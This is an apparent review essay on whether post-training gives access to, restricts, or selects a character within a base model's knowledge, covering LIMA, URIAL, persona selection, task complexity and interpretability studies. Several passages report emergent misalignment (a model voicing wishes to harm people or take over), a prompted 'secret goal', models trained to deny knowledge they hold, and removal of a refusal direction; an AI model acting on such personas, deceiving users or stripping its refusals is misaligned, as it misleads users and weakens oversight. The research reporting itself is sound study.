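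LoRA mostly changed how the models began their responses, and the rest stayed close to what the base model would have written. Full fine-tuning changed words throughout, and the new words often came from tuning examples that didn't fit the question. Asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model drew on tuning examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human experts traced 87% of a sample of false or unhelpful phrases from fully tuned models to related tuning examples, compared with 13.9% for LoRA. The study used small public datasets and left out preference training, so it is better evidence of what careless tuning can do than of how current assistants behave.

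Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested widely used models and found smaller losses. They counted the questions that each model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Without the correction, a model that guesses at random on four-option questions both times would appear to forget 19% of them.

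Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 caused low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means that 10% to 20% of questions went from right to wrong. Forgetting was worst in culture and general knowledge, and milder in larger models. Many maths questions instead went from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues attribute such gains largely to tuned models making better use of their existing knowledge when asked plainly.

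The researchers are equally cautious about apparent losses of knowledge, since a tuned model might still store a fact it no longer gives. One maths model trained with reinforcement learning seemed to have forgotten a great deal in every category. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it was mostly failing to follow the prompt, and some answers contained random text in several languages.

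## The view that tuning selects and refines a character

The third view is that a base model can produce many characters, and tuning mostly determines which of them answers the user. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named this view and gave its fullest statement in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI developer Anthropic, though they credit the idea to earlier writers, including Janus. They argue that a model learns in pre-training to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, because predicting what someone writes next often depends on what that person knows and wants. Post-training then elicits one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Users mostly deal with this character, so the way to predict an AI assistant's behaviour is to ask what the Assistant would do.

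### Training as evidence about a character

A forum copy of the post, *the persona selection model*, sets out the claim more formally. Pre-training leaves the model with many hypotheses about who the Assistant is. Each tuning example, made up of a request x and a response y, then counts as evidence. Characters who would have given that response become more probable, and the rest become less so. In symbols, for a possible character c,

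P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c | x) · P(y | x, c).

Suppose a base model treats a bare question as 90% likely to come from a quiz list, whose compiler usually goes on to another question, and 10% likely to be addressed to a helpful expert. The expert answers 90% of the time and the compiler 10%. Each tuning example in which a question gets an answer then multiplies the odds that the expert is responding by nine, so three examples raise them from 1:9 to 81:1, even if none is about music. The model now answers the Boardwalk question about 89% of the time, and it gets the band's name from what it learned in pre-training.

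The numbers are invented, and real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning purely as an update of this kind is somewhat too strong for the evidence. But the example shows what the view adds to the reweighting formula, which doesn't by itself explain how training affects requests it never covered. If one character gives all the answers, training that changes some of them should change the others too. That would explain how tuning on some topics gives access to others, which the access view needs. The character view also predicts side effects, because examples in which the Assistant refuses to discuss one drug are evidence of a cautious character, who may be cautious about other drugs too.

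The view allows post-training to teach new abilities. No character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach it. On this account, the model learns that the Assistant knows the format. The view also allows the Assistant to be inconsistent. A prompt full of examples in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests can get the model to agree to another, because the examples are strong evidence about which character is answering.

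### The evidence for characters

Evidence for this view comes from cases where training on one task changes a model's behavior on others. Researchers trained a model to insert security holes into code, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious person is one likely author of such code, so the training made a malicious character more probable. When the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious. The code was essentially the same in both cases, so it is hard to explain the difference only by which outputs the training made more likely.

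One commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that the theory could equally have explained the opposite result, a model that stayed harmless after training on insecure code, since most people who write such code are careless and mean no harm. A co-author replied that the training examples looked flagrant, and that the relevant comparison was with the model's behaviour before this training. The commenter still disagreed, but conceded that another result was harder to explain away. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. I think the commenter's request for surprising predictions made in advance is fair, since the post mostly explains results that researchers already had.

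The behavioural evidence includes a test of Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. It is hard to see how post-training would have rewarded this. The model apparently drew on writing about dangerous AI, in which an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips is a stock example. But because the researchers' sentence called for a secret goal, the test provides little evidence about what the Assistant pursues without such a prompt.

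Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' hidden states that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The default Assistant sits at one end, near helpful human professionals, and steering a model away from that end can make it stop presenting itself as an AI. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a related test that uses directions for traits such as "evil", taken from checkpoints of Olmo 3's pre-training, to steer its post-trained versions. Cocola and colleagues (2026) report in *Story Imprinting* that such directions emerge early in pre-training and still work after post-training.

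This is good evidence that tuned models reuse material from pre-training, but the restriction view predicts that too. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion in both base and tuned models and presents this as support for persona selection, but this is also evidence of reuse, which both views predict. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

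Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about human characters. In half of the stories, a helpful character had a habit of mentioning, for example, bees after someone told them not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character mentioned crows instead. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant showed the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%, averaged over versions with the animals swapped. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) made the Assistant dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive character's habit.

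The stories gave no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and probably no character in the pre-training text habitually mentions bees when told not to do something. It is therefore hard to describe this as selecting an existing character, which weakens the theory's claim that tuning selects one. Cocola and colleagues suggest that the habit carries over because the model's internal state in a chat resembles its state in stories about helpful people. This arguably strengthens the claim that models represent the Assistant much as they represent people.

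### What a request reaches

If this view is right, a plain request gets users what the Assistant would know and be willing to say. That is a great deal, because the Assistant is well informed and eager to help, but it may be less than the model stores.

Suppose a user asks what carries light through empty space. The Assistant would reply that light needs no medium. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 would reply that the luminiferous aether carries it, because people of his time believed this substance filled space. The model stores both modern physics and the Victorian belief, and the character determines which one it presents as true. The Assistant can also describe the aether to a user who asks about the history of physics, but a user talking to Darwin would need to change the character to get the modern answer.

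Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) tested whether playing such a character changes what the model represents as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas, including Darwin. The tuned models stayed in character on 98% of questions about identity. The researchers then applied truth probes to false statements that the character would have believed, such as the one about the aether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05.

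Heavier training had more effect. A method that trains in a character's whole worldview raised the scores by 0.12. Training that caused emergent misalignment raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, but the comparison is rough because the statements were different. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track something other than truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Still, the idea that different characters draw on the same facts seems about right for light role-play, and less reliable for training that changes a character deeply.

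Developers can also block answers on one subject while leaving the Assistant helpful on everything else. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it might play Alice by default and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the results, so he isn't lying, but the user still doesn't get an answer that the model stores.

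Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, looked for traces of the stored answer in cases like this. They used hazardous questions and separate evidence of what each model knew to compare false and honest denials with identical wording. A direction in the hidden states, built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, separated the false denials from the honest ones in two of four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. Directions built from honest and deceptive characters mostly tracked the wording of the reply. A model's hidden states can therefore contain a sign that it knows the answer while it denies knowing, but the experiment doesn't distinguish a lying Alice from an honest Bob.

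How developers train a model to withhold information may also matter. A model trained to keep its system prompt confidential could say that it can't disclose the prompt or that it has none. Marks and colleagues expect training on the second reply to favour a character who is more willing to lie. That could make the model's answers on unrelated subjects less trustworthy, which the mask picture alone gives no reason to expect.

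### Whether anything besides the Assistant acts

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all the goal-directed behaviour in an AI system. At one extreme, the model is a masked monster that has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. At the other, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters inside it. They place a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters, between these extremes. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might change personality whenever the user seemed bored, even if none of its characters cared about engagement. The switch from Alice to Bob would be another example.

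They give two main reasons to expect characters to explain most of the behaviour. Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and reusing a character is an easy way to fit training data made up of conversations. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. They had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement of this.

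They also report an experiment that fits poorly with the simplest version of the operating-system view. They wrote a user message saying that the Assistant's next task would be a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads, or helping to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message with the result of the toss, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

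So the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The model might have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits might have leaked into the other characters it simulates. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which explanation is right. The difference could matter a lot for access, because if something other than the Assistant also controls the output, understanding the Assistant won't be enough to predict what a user can get from the model.

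### Whether preference training is more than a mask

An earlier forum post, *The Relationship between RLHF and AI Psychology*, argues more directly against the mask picture. Its author reasons that some internal process must produce a model's behaviour, whether or not that process resembles human thought, and that training that changes the behaviour must also change the process. On this view, reinforcement learning from human feedback does more than teach a model to "pretend to be nice". The author concludes that such training is enough to keep language models from destroying the world, if they learn to generalise reliably.

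The commenter with the strongest objection accepted that tuning changes the model internally but denied that this makes it safe. Training might instead favour a "waluigi", forum slang for a character who is the opposite of the intended one but can behave the same way for a while. The author replied that this is the ordinary problem of getting models to generalise, which developers must solve for any advanced ability. The commenter answered that models are especially prone to learning the wrong goal, and that it is hard to check how they will behave in new situations.

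I think the objection succeeds. A change in behaviour implies a change in processing almost by definition, but we can't infer from it how much changed or what survived. The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found were also real internal changes, yet the original skill was still there underneath. The post refutes the claim that tuning leaves a model's internals unchanged, but few defenders of the restriction view need to make that claim.

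### Where the three views disagree

The table gives each view's most natural prediction on six questions that experiments can address. Some of these predictions are inferences, because the views' defenders haven't taken a position on every question.

| Question | Tuning gives access | Tuning only restricts | Tuning selects a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be added to a base model? | More than most users could put in a prompt | Only the right opening text | Enough to establish who is answering |
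| Do circuits change? | Existing circuits respond better to requests | Very little, apart from how strongly they act | Mostly reuse, with some additions for the Assistant |
| Is the means of access learned separately from facts? | Yes, so it works on new topics | There is little to learn, as the base model can already follow instructions | Yes, as part of a character who answers on any topic |
| How much stored knowledge comes out? | Most of it, on plain request | No more than from a well-prompted base model | What the Assistant would know and be willing to say |
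| What becomes of withheld content? | It stays, as an exception to general access | It stays intact and can return | It stays, and another character may give it |
| Can the model report on itself? | Yes, at least partly, when asked | No, it imitates text about AI | Best as the Assistant, but it may describe only the character |

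## How little has to be added to a base model before it answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They reasoned that if pre-training supplies nearly everything but the format, a small set of training examples should be enough. Other researchers have since tried to use less, with a fixed prompt, responses without requests, or three handwritten rules. The less they have to add before a base model answers, the more of the answer must already have been in it, so their results bear on the access view's claim that plain requests to a base model mostly miss what it stores.

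### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 requests with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 of the pairs from the question site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a creative writing forum on Reddit. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. The requests were varied, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant. They tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on this set, without preference training.

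Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new requests with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

Training on 750,000 tokens can't have taught the model all it needed to plan trips and speculate about alternate history, so the result is good evidence that the knowledge came from pre-training. The format also carried over to new kinds of request. Of 20 test requests unlike anything in the training set, the model handled 16 at least adequately, including nine excellently. But the hypothesis is also about capabilities, which a preference test measures poorly.

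### One prompt for every request

If tuning supplies only a format, a prompt might supply it instead. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how often a tuned model chooses different tokens from its base model. They had tuned models answer 1,000 requests. At each point in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. That token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The largest changes in rank were mostly for words such as "However", "sorry" and "Here". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first.

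This comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because the base model only has to continue an answer that the tuned model has begun. On its own, it might never have started one. Changing a few tokens can also matter a great deal if they include the final number in a calculation.

Lin and colleagues therefore tested whether a base model could answer well without tuning if it was given a suitable prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request. These contain a description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Mistral 7B with this prompt averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official tuned version, and Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67. The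 smaller Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33, slightly below its tuned version's 4.47.

These results weaken one argument for the access view, that ordinary users can't write the prompts a base model needs. URIAL's prompt doesn't change with the topic, so one person can write it and everyone else can type plain requests after it. The results also make Jozdien's guess that a good prompt could bring a base model close to a tuned one more plausible than the older experiments in section two did.

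The style of the examples mattered a lot, though. Plainly written examples raised Llama 2 7B's average only from 2.90 to 3.18, so a large part of URIAL's score may come from the AI judges giving higher scores to answers written in ChatGPT's style. Lin and colleagues also accept that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require tuning.

### Training without the requests

A tuning example could teach a model what good responses look like or how to match responses to requests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) separated these two possibilities by training Llama 2 7B and an early OLMo 7B on LIMA's responses alone, with each request left blank. In a blog post of the same title, Hewitt recalls expecting a model that produced nonsense.

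An AI judge compared models trained on responses alone with versions of the same base models tuned on full instruction-response pairs. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The response-only models won 43.3% of comparisons for Llama 2 and 43.7% for OLMo, while the untuned models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

Hewitt and colleagues' explanation was that base models can already match responses to requests. To test this, they paired requests at random and checked whether a model gave the right response to one request a higher probability than a good response to the other. Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after, and OLMo did so 74.5% and 74.3% of the time. The base models could therefore match responses to requests about as well as the tuned ones, but they gave a higher probability to something else, such as a further question.

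Making assistant-like responses more probable in general is then enough to make the model give the right one. The same can happen under the reweighting formula. For example, a reward for naming any band made "Oasis" the most likely answer to the Boardwalk question.

Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses begin by repeating the request, which could still have taught the model to match responses to requests. When they removed the repetition, OLMo's win rate barely changed.

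They then trained models on data that should have taught the wrong kind of response. Each model learned one narrow task, and the judge again compared its responses to general requests with those of the fully tuned version.

| Added to the base model | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
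| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 pieces of Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems gave a sensible account in prose when asked how the US states got their names. The model trained on maths problems also answered general requests, though it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, like the solutions in its training data. The exception was the model trained on chess games, which replied to almost everything with a list of moves, perhaps because nearly all chess games open in one of a few ways.

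### Three rules written by hand

Although tuning changes few tokens, the change may still be complex. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could be very difficult to work out which moves to change. They wrote the change to the model themselves to find out how simple it could be.

Their adapter leaves the base model's weights alone and adjusts its probabilities at each step:

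p(w) ∝ p_base(w) · exp(s(w)),

where w is a possible next token and s(w) is the total score that three rules give it.

- **End the response sooner.** The score of the token that ends the text rises steadily, from 0 at the start to 15 at the 250th token. Halfway there the score is 7.5, which multiplies that token's probability relative to an unaffected one by about 1,800.
- **Change the probability of 15 fixed tokens.** The left angle bracket, for instance, gets a score of −4, which makes it about 55 times less likely. Base models otherwise tend to copy the markers in the prompt, or to avoid answering with phrases that begin with "I".
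- **Avoid repetition.** Every token already in the response gets −1.5, which makes it about four and a half times less likely to appear again.

None of these rules refers to the request. Yet with all three, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its tuned version, about the same share as it won after training on maths problems. Removing any one rule lowered the rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

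Hewitt doubts that tuned models learn these particular rules, and describes the adapter as a proof that some simple change is enough. It is debatable what the change is enough for, since a model that loses three quarters of its comparisons is a poor assistant. Hewitt and colleagues printed three example answers, which they hadn't picked as the best, and found only one of them really good. The adapter shows that a base model can be very close to answering, but it shows much less about how well the model would answer.

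These experiments would be less surprising if the base models had already seen instruction-tuning data in pre-training. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, and OLMo's results resemble Llama 2's. But Hewitt and colleagues reported results with the three rules only for Llama 2, and they had no such assurance about its pre-training data.

### What the requests add

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently trained four newer models on responses alone, using three datasets. Human raters found 90% of Gemma 2 9B's answers acceptable, and 84% of Gemma 2 2B's. They also removed the requests from the examples in URIAL's prompt, leaving only the responses, and the base models' scores stayed about the same.

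The researchers also used InFoBench, which measures how many of the separate requirements in a detailed request a response meets. Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of them after training on instruction-response pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. Gemma 2 9B met 79% and 74%, respectively. One request was for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model trained on responses alone put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

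That difference affects how well users can direct the model. Base models already seem to have most of the ability to follow such details, and training on requests paired with responses makes that ability more precise.

### Where good style hides poor answers

Nearly all the evidence so far depends on people or AI judges choosing the better response. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) show in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* how badly those judgments can mislead. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the GSM8K copy got 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the same responses side by side, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24%.

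This is a serious problem for using win rates as evidence about capabilities. It means that URIAL's high scores and the 43% win rates can't show that a base model with a little help is as capable as a tuned one. It doesn't undo the finding that base models can match responses to requests, because that finding came from the models' probabilities.

Raghavendra and colleagues went on to tune models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

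P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b varies with the model and task. If b were 5, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.15, and doubling accuracy would take 32 times as many examples. So the returns diminish, but there is no point at which a small set has done the whole job. When the researchers sorted the mistakes in maths and multi-step questions, errors of format had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning went on falling.

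They take this as a sign that models don't learn all their capabilities in pre-training. That doesn't quite follow, because practice can also make a model use an existing skill more reliably. For instance, the base model that Karouzos and colleagues tested could already solve nearly all of its maths problems given enough attempts. The power law does rule out the stronger claim that a few examples are enough to get the best out of a model.

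Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning can add facts, using 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. A base model tuned on the events correctly answered 65 of 100 direct questions and 37 of 100 that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news. A model that had first been trained on multi-step questions answered 81 and 55. When the researchers put the relevant event in the prompt instead, the base model scored 34 on the two-step questions and the model trained on multi-step questions scored 71. Some of this advantage may come from the trained model's familiarity with the answer layout. Still, tuning can add facts, and it can help a model use facts given in the prompt. The first finding is consistent with the hypothesis, which says only that *almost* all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, but the second is harder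 to describe as a change of format.

### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A model turns its last hidden state h into a score for every token by multiplying it by a matrix W. Chen and colleagues froze everything else in a base model and trained only an addition to this matrix, so that the scores became

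(W + ΔW) h.

The researchers chose ΔW to make the base model's probabilities match those of its tuned version as closely as possible. Adding ΔW can make some tokens more likely than others, but it can't change the hidden states from which the model predicts the token at a given step. Anything the tuned model does better than the base model with ΔW must therefore come from changes in how those hidden states are computed.

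| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful responses | True and informative answers on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| With URIAL's prompt | 4.9% | 7% | 41% |
| With a new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Tuned version | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| With URIAL's prompt | 17.7% | 5% | 50% |
| With a new output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
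| Tuned version | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety and, across the two models, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in maths. The table also shows that URIAL's prompt did little to improve Llama 2 7B's arithmetic, even though the prompted model's responses had scored nearly as well as the tuned model's for general quality.

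In one problem about the price of pastries, the model with the new output layer set out its working just as the tuned model did. It correctly found that the three items cost $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894, while the tuned model gave the correct total of $694. The totals differ by a single digit, which would count the same in a tally of changed tokens as a change from "The" to "Here".

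Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning is largely but not entirely superficial, and that the part that isn't superficial involves reasoning and combining information. This conclusion depends on their choice of the output layer as the boundary between superficial and deep changes. Laubrock found that post-training changes how models use what they represent, and traced this change to much earlier layers. It would count as deep by Chen and colleagues' test, even though it might add no knowledge.

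### Counting the cost in bits

By this point researchers were using "superficial" to mean several things: few examples, short prompts, small changes to the weights, and changes near the output. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put these on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to do a task well when it can use the model.

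A task T consists of a range of possible inputs, with their probabilities, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at score d is the length of the shortest program that reaches an average score of at least d. If the program can also read a model's weights θ, this becomes the conditional complexity:

C(T at d | θ) = min { length of P : P, given θ, scores at least d on T }.

To answer a music quiz without a language model, a program would have to contain the names of many bands, venues and singers, and some way to understand the questions. A program that can use a language model might only need to pass on each question with the words "Answer with a name". The difference in length between the two programs is the amount of information the model contains about the quiz.

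According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, many useful tasks that require a very long program without a pre-trained model need only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cutoff for program length or score because they see no principled way to choose one. Instead, they plot the best score at each program length.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many working programs and measured their lengths. Some put a few examples in a prompt, some trained the model on examples before using it, and others contained a small set of extra weights. A program's length includes the Python script and any data or weights it needs, but not Python itself or its standard tools and libraries.

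They also compressed the examples using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Examples that the model already predicts well therefore take few bits to include.

With no help, the three base models got between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems right. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. The script for a prompt takes up 3,704 bits by itself, so if the program was a prompt, as most of the shortest ones were, the prompt added only about 650 bits. For translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

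### The replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition. A model can reach a good score with little added information and still need a great deal more to reach a better one. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits. That program was about 275 times as long as the 4,358-bit program and scored about six percentage points higher. Much longer programs hardly improved on its score.

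This reply seems right and fits the power law well, but it defends the hypothesis partly by weakening it. Zhou and colleagues' claim was about where nearly all capabilities come from. The new version is that many tasks have short programs that do relatively well, and without a threshold it is hard to say what result would refute it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues that training the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. On Olmo 3 7B, it required a long program and gave low accuracy on GSM8K, while other methods achieved higher accuracy with shorter programs. They see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only when a change to the output layer can bring it out.

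The length of the program is a good answer to how much information tuning must add. It doesn't settle whether a short program leaves the model's internal processing unchanged, because a few well-chosen bits could redirect a lot of computation.

### What tuning does to the cost

The results so far are for base models, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. They used GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether responses obey simple rules such as using only lower-case letters. The table gives the approximate program length beyond which scores improved little.

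| Model | Task | Program length | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, pre-trained | GSM8K | 5 million bits | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B, pre-trained | IFEval | 25 million bits | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B, pre-trained | GSM8K | 50 billion bits | 58.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B, post-trained | GSM8K | 10,000 bits | 82.8% |

With random weights, Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, however long the program. After pre-training, it could reach 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 million bits. Pre-trained SmolLM3 needed a program about as large as all its weights. After post-training, neither model gained much from programs longer than about 10,000 bits, which is a five-hundredth of the length Olmo 3 7B needed before post-training.

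When a user types a plain request, any other information needed for a good answer must already be in the model's weights. Conditional complexity measures how much information is missing. To reach high scores, a pre-trained model needed a lot of added information, while a post-trained one needed little. If the pre-trained model already had the ability to solve these problems, tuning cut the information needed to draw it out by a factor of hundreds. This is hard to explain if tuning only restricts what a model says, because filtering its outputs wouldn't make good answers so much easier to get.

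*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how little can remain to be added after tuning. Morris and colleagues started from the tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B and used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers (26 bytes), which raised its GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that a demonstration makes the model absorb the wording along with the method, whereas a reward indicates only whether the answer was right.

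Some of that improvement may be due to format. In another experiment from the same paper, with a different prompt and test set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. The score on AMC, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 30.0% to 54.5%. But Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training, so such a small update might help other model families less.

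### How far to trust the numbers

All of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' figures are upper bounds. A program of 5 million bits is enough for Olmo 3 7B to reach its best score, but a much shorter one may also work. The true saving from tuning could therefore be much smaller than five-hundredfold.

The choice of tests probably exaggerates the saving too. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, and the same training might help less with a task the developers hadn't anticipated. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this, and also ran the comparison on translation and a test of logical inference. Their pre-trained checkpoints also seem to predate a middle stage of training, which used 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3 7B and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3. If so, the saving attributed to post-training includes whatever that stage contributed.

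Besides making scores easier to reach, post-training raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program that the researchers tried brought the pre-trained model close to the higher score. The pre-trained model might already have had the ability without their methods bringing it out, or post-training might have added it. Post-training was extensive in these models. SmolLM3's used 37.5 billion tokens, 50,000 times as many as LIMA's.

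Finally, a program's length in bits measures information, not the effort that matters to a user. It leaves out the work of finding the program, and a very short program may take a long search to find or may have to train the model before it can answer anything. Each program also serves a single task, whereas users need a way to get answers on any topic, including those that nobody prepared for.

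## Whether tuning rewires the model or turns up what was there

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much information tuning has to add, but not what it changes inside the model. To find that out, researchers compare the components that a base model and its tuned version use for the same task. They usually describe the change as gating, in which existing components act more or less strongly, or rewiring, in which the model uses different components for the task. A wrapper that hides an old skill, like those in Jain and colleagues' small models, is closer to gating.

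All three views of tuning expect it to reuse much of what pre-training built, so finding the same components before and after tuning won't settle the dispute. More useful evidence would show what tuning adds, and whether changing the strength of existing components makes stored content easier to access.

### Where the facts are

Du and colleagues used causal patching between true and false statements to map where each model stores simple facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching had a strong effect at the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token of the prompt.

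The maps of the base and tuned models were almost the same. Across seven sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, the sizes of numbers and Spanish translations, the two maps had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.998. A version with only supervised tuning gave similar results. Tuning might have moved only the facts it covered, so one set consisted of facts from that version's tuning data. The correlation there was still 0.997.

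These correlations may overstate the similarity between the maps because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them, which removed the weaker differences. Individual points still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the strongest effects were in the same places, which would be unlikely if tuning had moved where the model stores facts.

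Du and colleagues then patched hidden states from one model into the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that tuning keeps the base model's way of representing facts and develops new ones alongside it. This counts against the view that tuning adds nothing, though a model can develop a new way of representing a fact without learning any new facts.

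The direction that separates true statements from false ones also survived tuning. A probe made from the base model's direction sorted the tuned model's hidden states about as accurately as a probe made from the tuned model's own. The base model's direction also steered the tuned model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" just as well.

The refusal direction did not transfer from the base model to the tuned one. The tuned Llama refused 98 of 100 harmful requests. It refused 1 when the researchers removed its own refusal direction from its hidden states, but still refused 95 when they removed the base model's direction instead. Adding the tuned model's direction made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8.

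The base model did have a refusal direction of its own. Adding it to the base model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, and adding it to the version with only supervised tuning raised them to 85%. The two tuned versions come from different developers and had different training data, so the later stages of post-training may not explain the difference between them. Either way, tuning seems to substantially rebuild refusal, even if probes can often still read the content that a model refuses to give.

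Du and colleagues also tried to explain why tuned models are more confident than base models. They looked at neurons that adjust a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. Base and tuned models had largely the same ones, so something else must cause the difference. They did not study instruction following, which they considered hard to define and hard to test in a base model. Their results show that stored facts stay where they were, but not how a plain request comes to retrieve them.

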